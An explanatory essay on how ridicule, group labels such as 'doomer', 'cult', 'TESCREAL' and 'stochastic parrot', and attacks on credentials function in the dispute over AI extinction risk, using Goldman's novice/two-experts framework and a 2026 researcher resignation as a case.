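# Ridicule, Labels and Status Attacks in Disputes About AI Risk

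## The dispute, the novice's problem and the kinds of attack

The dispute over AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Researchers, executives, philosophers and newspaper columnists take part. Besides publishing arguments, they mock each other, coin unflattering names for each other's groups and question each other's standing to speak. Most people who follow the dispute cannot check the technical arguments, but they can see the mockery and have to decide how much it should count.

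### The camps

Proponents argue that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe or human extinction. They worry that developers will build systems that act on their own and that nobody can control. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute returned to it in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

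Skeptics argue that this risk is negligible, badly framed or much exaggerated. Some expect AI to go well, or at least no worse than earlier inventions did. *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, a column in TechCentral.ie, compares the fear of AI to older scares over genetically modified food and "grey goo" (tiny self-copying machines that would eat the biosphere), and predicts that in thirty years someone will be writing about the great AI panic of the 2020s. Other skeptics think that talk of extinction distracts from serious harm AI is already doing, including lost jobs, stolen creative work, data centers' heavy energy use and the growing power of a few companies. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Prospect that rules written for an imagined future leave today's technology ungoverned.

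The quarrel between proponents and these present-harms skeptics hardened in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) traces most of the quarrel to how likely each side thinks AI is to escape human control. The paper also warns that the two camps are caricatures, since many people hold some opinions from each. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), for example, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz doubts the extinction forecasts because she thinks nobody is in a position to make them, but she also complains that the people who bear most of the risk from AI do not make the decisions.

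### The arguments of September 2026

On the night of 8 to 9 September 2026, the 27-year-old British researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving both Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the field of AI, as the Czech magazine Computertrends reported in *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI*. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge quantities of text. He accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what their builders intend), replied that Coxon was right. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent but rated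 the risk from current models as low.

People had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Ghaffary in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*.

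Other informed people disagreed. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected the warning. Computertrends noted that a number of researchers put the risk of extinction far lower than Hubinger does, or at zero, because they do not expect the sudden leap in capabilities that he fears. The security experts whom Peter Hall interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* wanted tighter oversight without panic. Some people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta or Google DeepMind laughed, with answers such as "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, the Albanian news site Mesazhi's retelling of a BBC report.

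Published forecasts did not help much. The Irish Times compared two of them. In 2023, a group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5 percent probability that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. In another study, which also questioned other experts, 89 "superforecasters" (people with better than average records of prediction) gave a 0.38 percent probability of extinction through AI by the end of this century. The two figures cover different events and periods, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. Véliz concludes that we can learn little about the world from such numbers. That may be right, but a reader still has to decide whether to support a law or, as in the newspaper's headline, whether to pay into a pension. Linehan (2026), another columnist at the same paper, states the reader's difficulty in his title, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*

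### Goldman's novice and two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman had described this predicament in general terms twenty-five years earlier. In what Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the "novice/2-experts problem", two people who both claim expertise make claims that cannot both be true. A novice has to decide which of them to trust, and either has no opinions about the subject or too little confidence in them to use them. Time, cost or ability prevents the novice from becoming an expert first. Goldman asks whether someone in that position can still have good grounds for trusting one expert more than the other. He lists five places to look:

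- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- the agreement of other experts with one side or the other
- appraisals by "meta-experts", meaning people who assess the experts, including the institutions that grant their credentials
- evidence about the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

The experts' arguments are the obvious place to start, but they are what a novice is least able to judge. Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check. A novice also cannot easily judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Goldman therefore separates two ways in which an argument can justify belief. In the direct way, the listener sees that the premises are true and support the conclusion. In the indirect way, the listener watches how the two experts perform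 and infers which of them knows more. Suppose that one expert answers every piece of evidence the other brings, and the other never answers in return. Goldman calls this pattern "dialectical superiority". The novice cannot tell whether the answers are correct, but one good explanation of the pattern is that the first expert has more information, or better methods for using it, and is therefore more likely to be right.

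He warns that the sign can mislead. Quick and fluent answers may show that an expert has thought about the objections before, but a trained debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression. The inference also requires a fairly full exchange, such as the one between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the writer Scott Alexander in 2026. A novice who follows the dispute through short posts and newspaper summaries sees very little of who answered whom.

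Counting experts looks easier. Goldman's objection is that a second opinion may add nothing to the first. Imagine a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Ten thousand of them give a novice no more reason to accept his view than he does alone. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false).

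If the two sides are equal, Y would have been equally likely to agree with X whether X was right or wrong. Y can satisfy the condition without working in isolation, as long as Y examined X's reasons critically and had some chance of catching a mistake. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions holds in general. He argues that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption.

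It is hard to tell how much of the support for Coxon is independent. Hubinger studies the problem professionally and may well have reached his opinion on his own, but he and Coxon worked for the same company. Skeptical commentators may likewise have picked up their objections from one another.

Credentials share some of this weakness, because Goldman treats them as a form of agreement in which an institution certifies people who have mastered what it already considers fundamental. People in this dispute also disagree about which credentials matter. Proponents can point to Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI and called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects in Prospect that the press treats industry insiders as the experts and ignores other relevant kinds of expertise. A novice who takes either side on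 which credentials matter has already partly decided the original question.

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a statement that only experts can assess today. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, which takes an astronomer to predict but which any passer-by will be able to confirm on the day. A prediction of human extinction can't be checked this way, since nobody would survive to confirm it. Skeptics often turn instead to the bad record of past predictions of doom, but other people made most of those predictions, about other technologies. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for a common social pattern behind them, but concedes at the outset that each prediction's reasoning needs separate evaluation. Smaller predictions seem more useful to a novice, such as predictions about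 what AI systems will be able to do next year or how they will misbehave in tests.

### Kinds of attack

Mockery is not one of Goldman's five sources, but it could carry information that belongs to one of them, depending on the kind of attack.

Ridicule presents a claim as laughable. The simplest example is "Lol". Ridicule can also come with a reason, as when the TechCentral.ie columnist writes that automation eliminates jobs "but it doesn't mean it's flippin' Skynet" (the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films) and supports this with a history of earlier scares. Present-harms skeptics have also been ridiculed. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, some people in the alignment camp have dismissed their concerns as dumb.

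Ridicule of a person targets the speaker rather than the argument. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported calls to slow AI development, The Irish Times quoted with approval a radio satirist's remark that he was "dead behind the eyes". The remark has no bearing on whether a slowdown is wise.

A label is a name for a group or a view that both describes and judges it. The most common label for proponents is "doomer", which describes them as expecting disaster and suggests that their gloom is a matter of temperament.

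A status attack tries to lower a speaker's standing. The essay in Prospect introduces Coxon as a "junior researcher" and later calls him and Hubinger "mere foot soldiers", an odd description of Hubinger, who leads a research area. Mentioning someone's rank is not in itself an attack. Ghaffary also calls Coxon a rank-and-file staffer, but does so to explain why the reach of his posts was surprising. The Prospect essay uses his rank to suggest that readers trusted him too much. That argument has some merit, because experience is weak evidence of expertise, but it would be stronger if senior people disagreed with him. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, says that more senior employees there tend to be more worried.

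An ad hominem is fallacious when it asks the audience to reject a claim because of a fact about the person making it that has no bearing on the claim. Two invented examples are "Coxon is 27, so AI will not escape human control" and "he works for Meta, so his objection to the extinction scenario fails". Real examples are rarely so clear-cut. Replying "lol" is, in a sense, not fallacious, because someone who only laughs has not offered an argument.

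Remarks about a person's financial interests sound like ad hominem attacks, but they are often legitimate. Goldman says that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, the novice should trust that one less. Interests can also distort the judgment of sincere people. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors.

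The computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall questioned the companies' motives when she said that some of the September warnings could be "PR and marketing", at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI were both approaching sales of shares to the public. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, makes the broader charge that apocalyptic ideas feed the industry's hype and its demand for capital. Coxon denied in his original posts that the fear was a marketing stunt. A novice can at least look into the charge by asking who owns shares and who stands to gain from which law. The same questions apply to skeptics. Colin Fraser, who told the BBC that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that end in human deaths, is a data scientist at Meta, which also sells AI and has reason to want the public calm.

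A person's word deserves less weight when they have a stake in the issue, especially if they offer nothing else to support their claim. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate, so a novice should give considerable weight to his position and employer when judging it. They matter much less when he has published the steps of an argument, because critics with other interests can examine those steps. O'Connell's charge, even if it is entirely correct, explains why warnings spread but doesn't establish whether they are true.

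### Replies and second-order evidence

All of this is second-order evidence, which concerns how reliable a speaker is rather than the claim itself. It includes credentials, conflicts of interest and conduct in argument. Piero Avitabile and Alessandro Demichelis focus on conduct in *Expanding epistemic public trust* (2024), building on Goldman and on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who distrusts speakers who keep repeating a publicly refuted claim without answering the refutation. They propose that experts should say "p, because q" and not just "p", so that people who cannot judge q themselves can at least ask another expert about it.

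Their example comes from an Italian talk show in April 2021. The politician Claudio Borghi said that, according to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, lockdowns had brought little or no benefit against COVID-19. The scientist Andrea Crisanti answered that the nullity of this remark spoke for itself. Borghi also told Crisanti that his expertise was in mosquitoes, not human viruses. This time Crisanti gave a reason, which was that epidemics have ecological features that do not depend on which organism causes the disease. Avitabile and Demichelis hold that only the second answer gave viewers grounds to trust him. They add in a footnote that Ioannidis appeared on the same program a week later and corrected what Borghi had attributed to him. The claim Crisanti first dismissed was therefore shaky, but viewers could not have learned that from his dismissal.

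A substantive reply states the opponent's argument in a form the opponent would recognize and gives a reason against one of its steps. The researchers who deny that capabilities will leap ahead have the start of such a reply, because proponents like Hubinger rely on that leap. The history of technology panics is a reason for doubt but does not rebut any particular step. Proponents have to meet the same standard, so they cannot answer a critic by repeating a warning more urgently. For example, a former OpenAI colleague of Coxon's told the BBC that the new alarm seemed exaggerated because it lacked detail and evidence. Mesazhi relates that Coxon had raised the possibility of AI agents making and using biological weapons without explaining how that would happen.

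A novice who meets ridicule instead of a substantive reply can take one of three views. The first is that the novice should trust the mocker less, because a speaker with a good reply would have given it. The second is that ridicule can be deserved and useful, because some claims are absurd and laughter conveys this to the public faster than a patient rebuttal. The third is that ridicule is weak evidence about who is right, because people mock about as readily when they are right as when they are wrong (the likelihood ratio is close to one).

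## The labels "doomer," "cult" and "TESCREAL"

A label gives a novice more to check than a laugh does, because it contains a claim about the people it names. Calling a group a cult, for example, is a claim about how its members live and think. Even if that claim is true, it may have no bearing on what AI will do, so a novice has to ask both whether the label fits and what would follow if it did.

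### "Doomer"

The word "doomer" is older than the dispute over AI. By 2008, people on internet forums about peak oil (the point at which world oil production begins its final decline) were using it for those who expected industrial society to collapse. About ten years later, users of the message board 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a sad young man who smokes and has given up on the future, one of several characters with names modeled on "boomer". By early 2023, followers of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology and especially AI to advance without restrictions, were using "doomer" and "decel" (short for decelerationist) for anyone who wanted to slow down.

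Few people who use the word "doomer" define it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about panics over technology, defined it in *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (Techdirt, 2023). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had asked whether he counted as a doomer if he doubted that robots would take over but feared that AI-generated misinformation would undermine democracy. Weiss-Blatt answered with a checklist that describes a doomer as someone who makes up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, has no evidence for them, has consumed too much science fiction, demands that AI be stopped, believes that only they and a chosen few can stop it, and wants the frightened public to pay for the effort. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, added that doomers ignore the costs of what they propose. In Weiss-Blatt's judgment, Marcus did not meet all seven conditions, but Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane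 Technology did.

The two camps disagree about whether proponents have any evidence, so a novice who accepts the checklist has already accepted the skeptics' conclusion. Thierer's condition is easier to check, and it fits Yudkowsky badly because he has openly stated an alarming trade-off. He suggested that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a nuclear war, and Weiss-Blatt attacks him for it in the same article.

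Other writers use "doomer" much more loosely. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied it to people who expect AI to kill everyone, people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and people who expect mass unemployment. Among those who use it only for extinction, some mean people who put the chance of catastrophe above 80 percent, and others mean anyone who thinks the danger is worth worrying about. Hubinger, whose estimate is more than 10 percent, therefore gets the same label as Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who gives extinction a 5 or 10 percent chance expects humanity to survive, so "doomer" describes them falsely, whether their reasons for alarm are good or bad.

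Stephen Messer, who co-founded the AI company Collective[i], argues in *The death of humanity* (2026) that doomers spent the years from about 2013 to 2023 predicting mass unemployment. When the jobs didn't disappear, he says, the same people switched to predicting extinction, because they need AI to be dangerous in order to feel important. He reports that the American unemployment rate stayed between 4.3 and 4.5 percent through 2025 and the first three quarters of 2026, which does count against anyone who predicted mass unemployment by now. But his history is wrong. Bostrom was already warning of extinction in *Superintelligence* in 2014, and in June 2023 Andreessen called extinction "the first and original AI doomer risk" and treated worries about social harm as a later offshoot.

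None of these writers has measured whether proponents are gloomier people than skeptics. If they are, a novice can treat that gloominess as a possible source of bias, like a financial stake. It would be a reason to give less weight to an estimate given without supporting reasons, but not to a published argument.

Another objection to "doomer," apart from its rudeness, is that it describes a kind of person rather than a belief. Someone who says "I think the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent" can revise that number when a new result appears. Once people sort each other this way, revising the number starts to look like leaving a group, and those who disagree become a group too. Outsiders use the label more often than its targets do, which makes it convenient for summarizing a position and then ignoring it.

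The usual reply is that proponents have never settled on an alternative name. "AI safety" now also covers research that has little to do with extinction. Some proponents tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", which even Andreessen called clear, but few people adopted it. "AI pessimist" would include Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who are pessimistic about AI but scorn talk of extinction. A movement that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on a political program can expect others to name it, and some people who work on AI safety call themselves "doomers" without contempt. Skeptics also complain that proponents call them "deniers". These points may justify a short name for people who think extinction is likely, but hardly its use for someone who worries about paralegals' jobs.

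By 2025 American officials were also using the word "doomer". That August David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because no company's model had improved itself quickly enough to leave the others behind. After Coxon's resignation in September 2026 the tone became more partisan. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and some of its largest donors fund work on AI risk.

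The Dossier, a newsletter that took the administration's side, grouped Coxon with Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and accused the "doomers" of building a cartel. Amodei had called for outside monitoring and slower development, and The Dossier predicts that smaller competitors could not afford to comply. It adds that Dustin Moskovitz, a large donor to the Democrats and an early investor in Anthropic, has given heavily to institutions that warn about AI. The cost to small companies is a serious question about regulation, and a novice could look for evidence on it. But a rule can protect both the public and the companies that asked for it, so even proof of a cartel would not show how large the danger is.

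In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston makes the charge of hidden money against people who attack AI safety advocates. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, and identified dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, one of which was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". Versions of these attacks had circulated for a long time, but all nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups close to the industry, such as Leading the Future.

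A tie to the industry doesn't prove payment from it. Johnston looked for accounts that pushed the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of critics have such ties. A resignation that attracted so much attention would also have provoked many critics without any prompting, and he names several, including the commentator Mike Adams, who have no known connection to the industry. Johnston also has a side in the dispute, having founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies. He concedes that many groups warning about AI are well funded. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI and funds some of the political advocacy against regulating it. If industry money did spread the word "doomer", a novice should treat thousands of hostile posts as the views of far fewer people, though the critics' arguments would still need an answer.

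### "Cult"

Andreessen's essay appeared on June 6, 2023. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, called it a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. In the part about extinction, Andreessen first argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He writes that it has not gone through the evolution that gave animals a drive to survive, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asks what observation could prove people who warn of extinction wrong, and complains that they mostly fail to answer. He then turns to their motives, which he says he would not normally do. He thinks some of them exaggerate the danger of their own work to make it look important, and others earn their living from worry. He explains the most extreme views by saying that "AI risk" has become a cult.

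As evidence, he mentions California's long history of cults and the support of wealthy donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in fraud. He then copies Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserts AI terms in brackets. Millenarians believe that society is about to change completely, that only dramatic events can change the world, and that a devoted group will bring the change about or survive it. They expect a purified world to follow, in which believers are rewarded.

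Proponents do expect a complete change, but so does Andreessen, who thinks AI may be the best thing civilization has ever created. The reward fits proponents badly, because they expect to die in the disaster along with everyone else. Andreessen gets around this in his bracketed notes by counting a ban on AI as the purified world and public acknowledgment that proponents were right as the reward. Terms interpreted this loosely would also fit people who campaigned against nuclear weapons.

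The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objects that calling people cultists doesn't answer the question of whether it will. He is right about the passage on cults, though a little unfair to Andreessen, whose comparison of AI to a toaster is the start of a substantive reply.

The label "cult" could still be accurate, and it would matter if it were. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host Spencer Greenberg guesses that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start calling a group "cult-y" when it has three or four of them. One such trait is strongly held beliefs that differ from those of the surrounding society. This trait is harmless by itself, and early opponents of slavery had it too. Insularity, deference to a leader and difficulty of leaving matter more to a novice, because each can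 sustain a false belief.

The rationalist community is the obvious place to test the "cult" charge. It formed around the Sequences, a series of blog posts by Yudkowsky on how to think clearly, and many of its members expect AI to cause human extinction unless people make a great effort to prevent it. Yudkowsky saw the danger of cultishness himself, though that doesn't show that his readers avoided it. In his 2007 essay *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, he wrote that any group with an unusual goal drifts toward cultishness unless its members keep working against it, just as a house in summer warms up when the air conditioner stops. He wanted people to ask how cultish a group is, and in what respects, rather than whether it is a cult.

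Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) describes perhaps half a dozen small groups in and around the rationalist community that adopted very strange beliefs. Brennan spoke to ten people who had been associated with such groups, and to others who remembered the community's early years.

The clearest case of insularity is Leverage Research, which tried to develop a complete theory of human psychology. Its researchers lived together and mostly dated and socialized with each other, and Leverage handled their meals, transport and mail. One interviewee suggested judging whether a project is a cult by whether its members regularly leave the house. Research groups within Leverage kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier ones could not correct the others. Some members came to believe in demons, which began as a metaphor for mental processes that pass from one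 person to another.

Deference was worst in Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. When a follower objected to something the leader did, the leader consulted several other followers, and if only one took his side, he sent that one to talk to the dissenter. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". The charge fits Yudkowsky less well. According to Brennan, he has stayed out of efforts to organize the community, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation.

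Leaving was hardest for people with nowhere else to go. Many members of the damaging groups were poor, mentally ill or cut off from their families, and they relied on the group for housing and friends. Some former Leverage researchers felt helpless after they left. But not every intense group ended this way. Members of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, also believed the future depended on them. One of them, Mike Blume, arrived depressed and unemployed, learned to program there and now works as a programmer.

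The worst case is a loose group called the Zizians, which has been linked to six violent deaths. Andreessen warned in 2023 that some cults end in violence, and this case supports him. Brennan traces the violence mainly to an obscure theory of decision-making, under which people should always escalate when threatened. Fear of AI also contributed. People who believed that humanity would soon die out, but lacked the skills to help, joined any project that would accept them. Believing that so much was at stake also made small quarrels seem momentous.

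Ten interviews can't show how common any of this is, particularly when most of them concern groups that went wrong. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Brennan is a rationalist and knew many of the people involved, including former partners, which gave Brennan unusual access but made detachment difficult. The evidence supports a limited charge against several small groups, and Brennan thinks the wider community functions well. Andreessen's charge covered "AI risk" as a whole, which includes people such as Hinton, who became worried through decades of research on neural networks rather than through the rationalist community.

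Suppose Andreessen was right about all of them anyway. Goldman's condition for when a second believer adds evidence shows what a novice would lose. Say that people who judge the question for themselves each come to believe in a serious risk with probability 0.6 if the risk is real and 0.3 if it is not. One such believer doubles the odds that the risk is real, since 0.6/0.3 = 2. Ten independent believers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

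Now let one member think for himself, while each of the other nine copies him 80 percent of the time and judges independently the rest of the time. Given that he believes in the risk, each of the others will also believe in it with probability

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 if the risk is real, and

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 if it is not.

Each of the nine then multiplies the odds by 0.92/0.86, or about 1.07. Together, all ten members multiply the odds by only about 3.7, compared with 1,024 for ten independent believers. The numbers are invented, but more copying always moves the result closer to the effect of one person's opinion. Copying does not make the members' agreement evidence against their belief, and the calculation does not include their reasons.

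Agreement among skeptics is also weaker evidence when they influence each other. Partners at the same venture capital firm don't judge AI risk independently, and neither do accounts on X that repeat each other's posts about doomers. Critics have also called effective accelerationism cult-like.

### "TESCREAL"

Enthusiasts for AI are the main users of "doomer" and "cult". "TESCREAL" comes from people who are hostile to the AI industry. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, she and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym in 2023. Torres had been a longtermist, one of the groups that it covers, before deciding that longtermism was harmful. The seven parts, with the definitions that Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, gives for them, are:

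- Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely or gain new senses
- Extropianism, the belief that humanity should settle space and create or become many kinds of "posthuman" minds
- Singularitarianism, the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- Cosmism, which is nearly the same as extropianism
- Rationalism, meaning the community around Yudkowsky
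- Effective altruism
- Longtermism, the belief that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics

The acronym has spread well beyond its authors. Brennan notes endorsements in Scientific American and the Financial Times.

Gebru and Torres set out their full argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in First Monday in 2024. They try to explain why AI companies set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly anything a person can. They start with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, separates this first wave of eugenics from a second, which relies on genetic engineering and other new technology. Transhumanism connects the two. The biologist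 Julian Huxley, a committed eugenicist, promoted the word in 1957, and an organized movement followed in the late 1980s. Gebru and Torres argue that the other six ideologies grew out of transhumanism or share members and ideas with it, and that people who hold them founded and funded the companies now trying to build AGI.

Gebru and Torres conclude that the attitudes of the old eugenicists, including racism and ableism, remain widespread in the effort to build AGI. They argue that, as a result, AI systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while the builders escape accountability by talking about "safety" and benefiting humanity. Their engineering argument, which does not depend on the history, is that nobody has defined what an AGI is for, so nobody can specify what it should be able to do or test whether it does so safely. They argue that researchers should therefore build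 systems for defined tasks, for which it is possible to develop safety protocols.

The overlap between these movements is easy to confirm. Yudkowsky and Bostrom fit nearly every letter of the acronym, and Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence* how genetic selection could raise human intelligence. The founders of DeepMind met an early investor, Peter Thiel, at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. Brennan, who rejects most of what Torres says, agrees that the concept can help a confused outsider. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will shape the whole future and that minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar.

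James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticized the idea in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), before the paper came out in First Monday. Their main complaint is that the acronym lumps together thinkers and movements that disagree, and presents them as a single reactionary force with a cabal of Silicon Valley elites behind it. They compare this to a conspiracy theory. They want a left-wing futurism that keeps the hope of improving human life through technology and corrects the flaws of these philosophies, so the label affects them personally. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and he and Sennesh criticized the acronym again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

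Calling Gebru and Torres's argument a conspiracy theory goes too far, because it does not depend on a secret plan. The people they describe published their views and often worked together openly. The complaint that they lump together people with different beliefs is stronger. Brennan notes that an effective altruist may accept the case for worrying about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies. Globaia, which has turned the paper into a data set, includes much the same warning.

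Hughes and Sennesh also object that their opponents judge a movement by its intellectual ancestry. Committed eugenicists founded much of modern statistics too, and nobody rejects a statistical test for that reason. A movement may inherit its ancestors' attitudes, but showing this requires examining what its members now say and do. The argument is also easy to use against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their rhetoric about apocalyptic religion to Christian theology and political thought of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if that genealogy is accurate too, it can't show that Gebru and Torres are wrong.

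If the whole history in *The TESCREAL Bundle* is correct, a novice has a reason to be careful with proponents' value judgments. Torres worries that longtermists would neglect or harm people alive today for the sake of trillions who might live later. That would be a good reason to look closely at whom a longtermist's preferred policy might harm or neglect, but it would not show whether AI can escape human control. The case for worrying about AI also doesn't depend on longtermism, since an extinction within thirty years would kill people who are alive now. Brennan argues that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, because whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might soon cause extinction.

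The TESCREAL label also can't help a novice choose between Yudkowsky and Andreessen, because it applies to both. Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces AI's boosters and its "doomers" to common origins. It criticizes many of the same people for believing in a technological paradise, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that proponents of AI risk arguments are gloomy by temperament. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that, if technology keeps developing at its current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certain eventually, and reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On whether anyone should go on building AGI, Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen.

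## The label "stochastic parrot," the label "denier" and attacks on credentials

Timnit Gebru helped write the paper that gave AI's critics their best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot," three years before *The TESCREAL Bundle* appeared. Unlike "doomer," the phrase refers to a machine rather than a person, but people on both sides of the dispute also use it as an insult.

### What "stochastic parrot" meant

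A large language model learns from its training text which words are likely to follow others. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether researchers should keep making these models bigger. Much of the paper concerns the cost of training them and the prejudices they absorb from the web. The phrase "stochastic parrot", in which "stochastic" means governed by chance, comes from a passage on why readers take the output for meaningful writing. The paper defines a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to probabilities about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

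In lecture slides, Bender (2024) defines form as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the speech organs, and meaning as the relationship between such forms and something outside language. The word "coffee," for example, has a meaning because people connect it with a drink. A model trained only on text has no access to the drink, so by this definition it has no access to the word's meaning, however much text it is trained on.

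In 2020 Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had made the same point with a story. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't give any useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

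The octopus story combines a claim about meaning, that the octopus doesn't know what the messages are about, with a forecast about capability, that it will therefore fail at something important. People who argue about stochastic parrots often treat these as one claim. In 2021 Bender and colleagues mostly kept to the claim about meaning. They accepted that a model might manipulate form well enough to "cheat its way through tests" of understanding, but doubted that higher scores would lead toward machines that understand language. They did not name a task that language models would never manage or a year when progress would stop.

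In a February interview with Tech Brew (2021), Bender explained that the metaphor was meant to warn readers. People who see well-formed English apply meaning to it, she said, and are easily fooled into thinking that the computer has said something.

### How the phrase became a taunt

In December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman posted "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Cognitive Resonance's *In defense of stochastic parrots* quotes the post before defending the metaphor as useful.

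Altman's joke implies that people also produce sentences by predicting what comes next, so the label doesn't put a language model below a person. He gave no support for the claim about people, and the 2021 paper had already rejected it, arguing that people who talk to each other have something to convey and keep track of what the other person knows. Whether human thought can be reduced to some kind of prediction is still an open question. A novice who saw only the post would have learned only that Altman, who runs a company that sells language models, disliked the phrase.

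Critics of AI were using the phrase more loosely. In early 2023, while working at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *Should GPT exist?*, which listed the complaints that reached him. One was that GPT was "merely" a stochastic parrot, a glorified autocomplete that made laughable mistakes. In January 2024 the American Dialect Society voted the phrase the top AI-related term of the previous year. Its *2023 Word of the Year Vote* defines a stochastic parrot as a language model that can generate plausible text "without having any understanding". The definition states the conclusion of the argument about form and meaning but omits the argument itself. Ben Zimmer, who oversaw the choice of candidates, told the language museum Planet Word that the stochastic parrot paper had punctured the hype.

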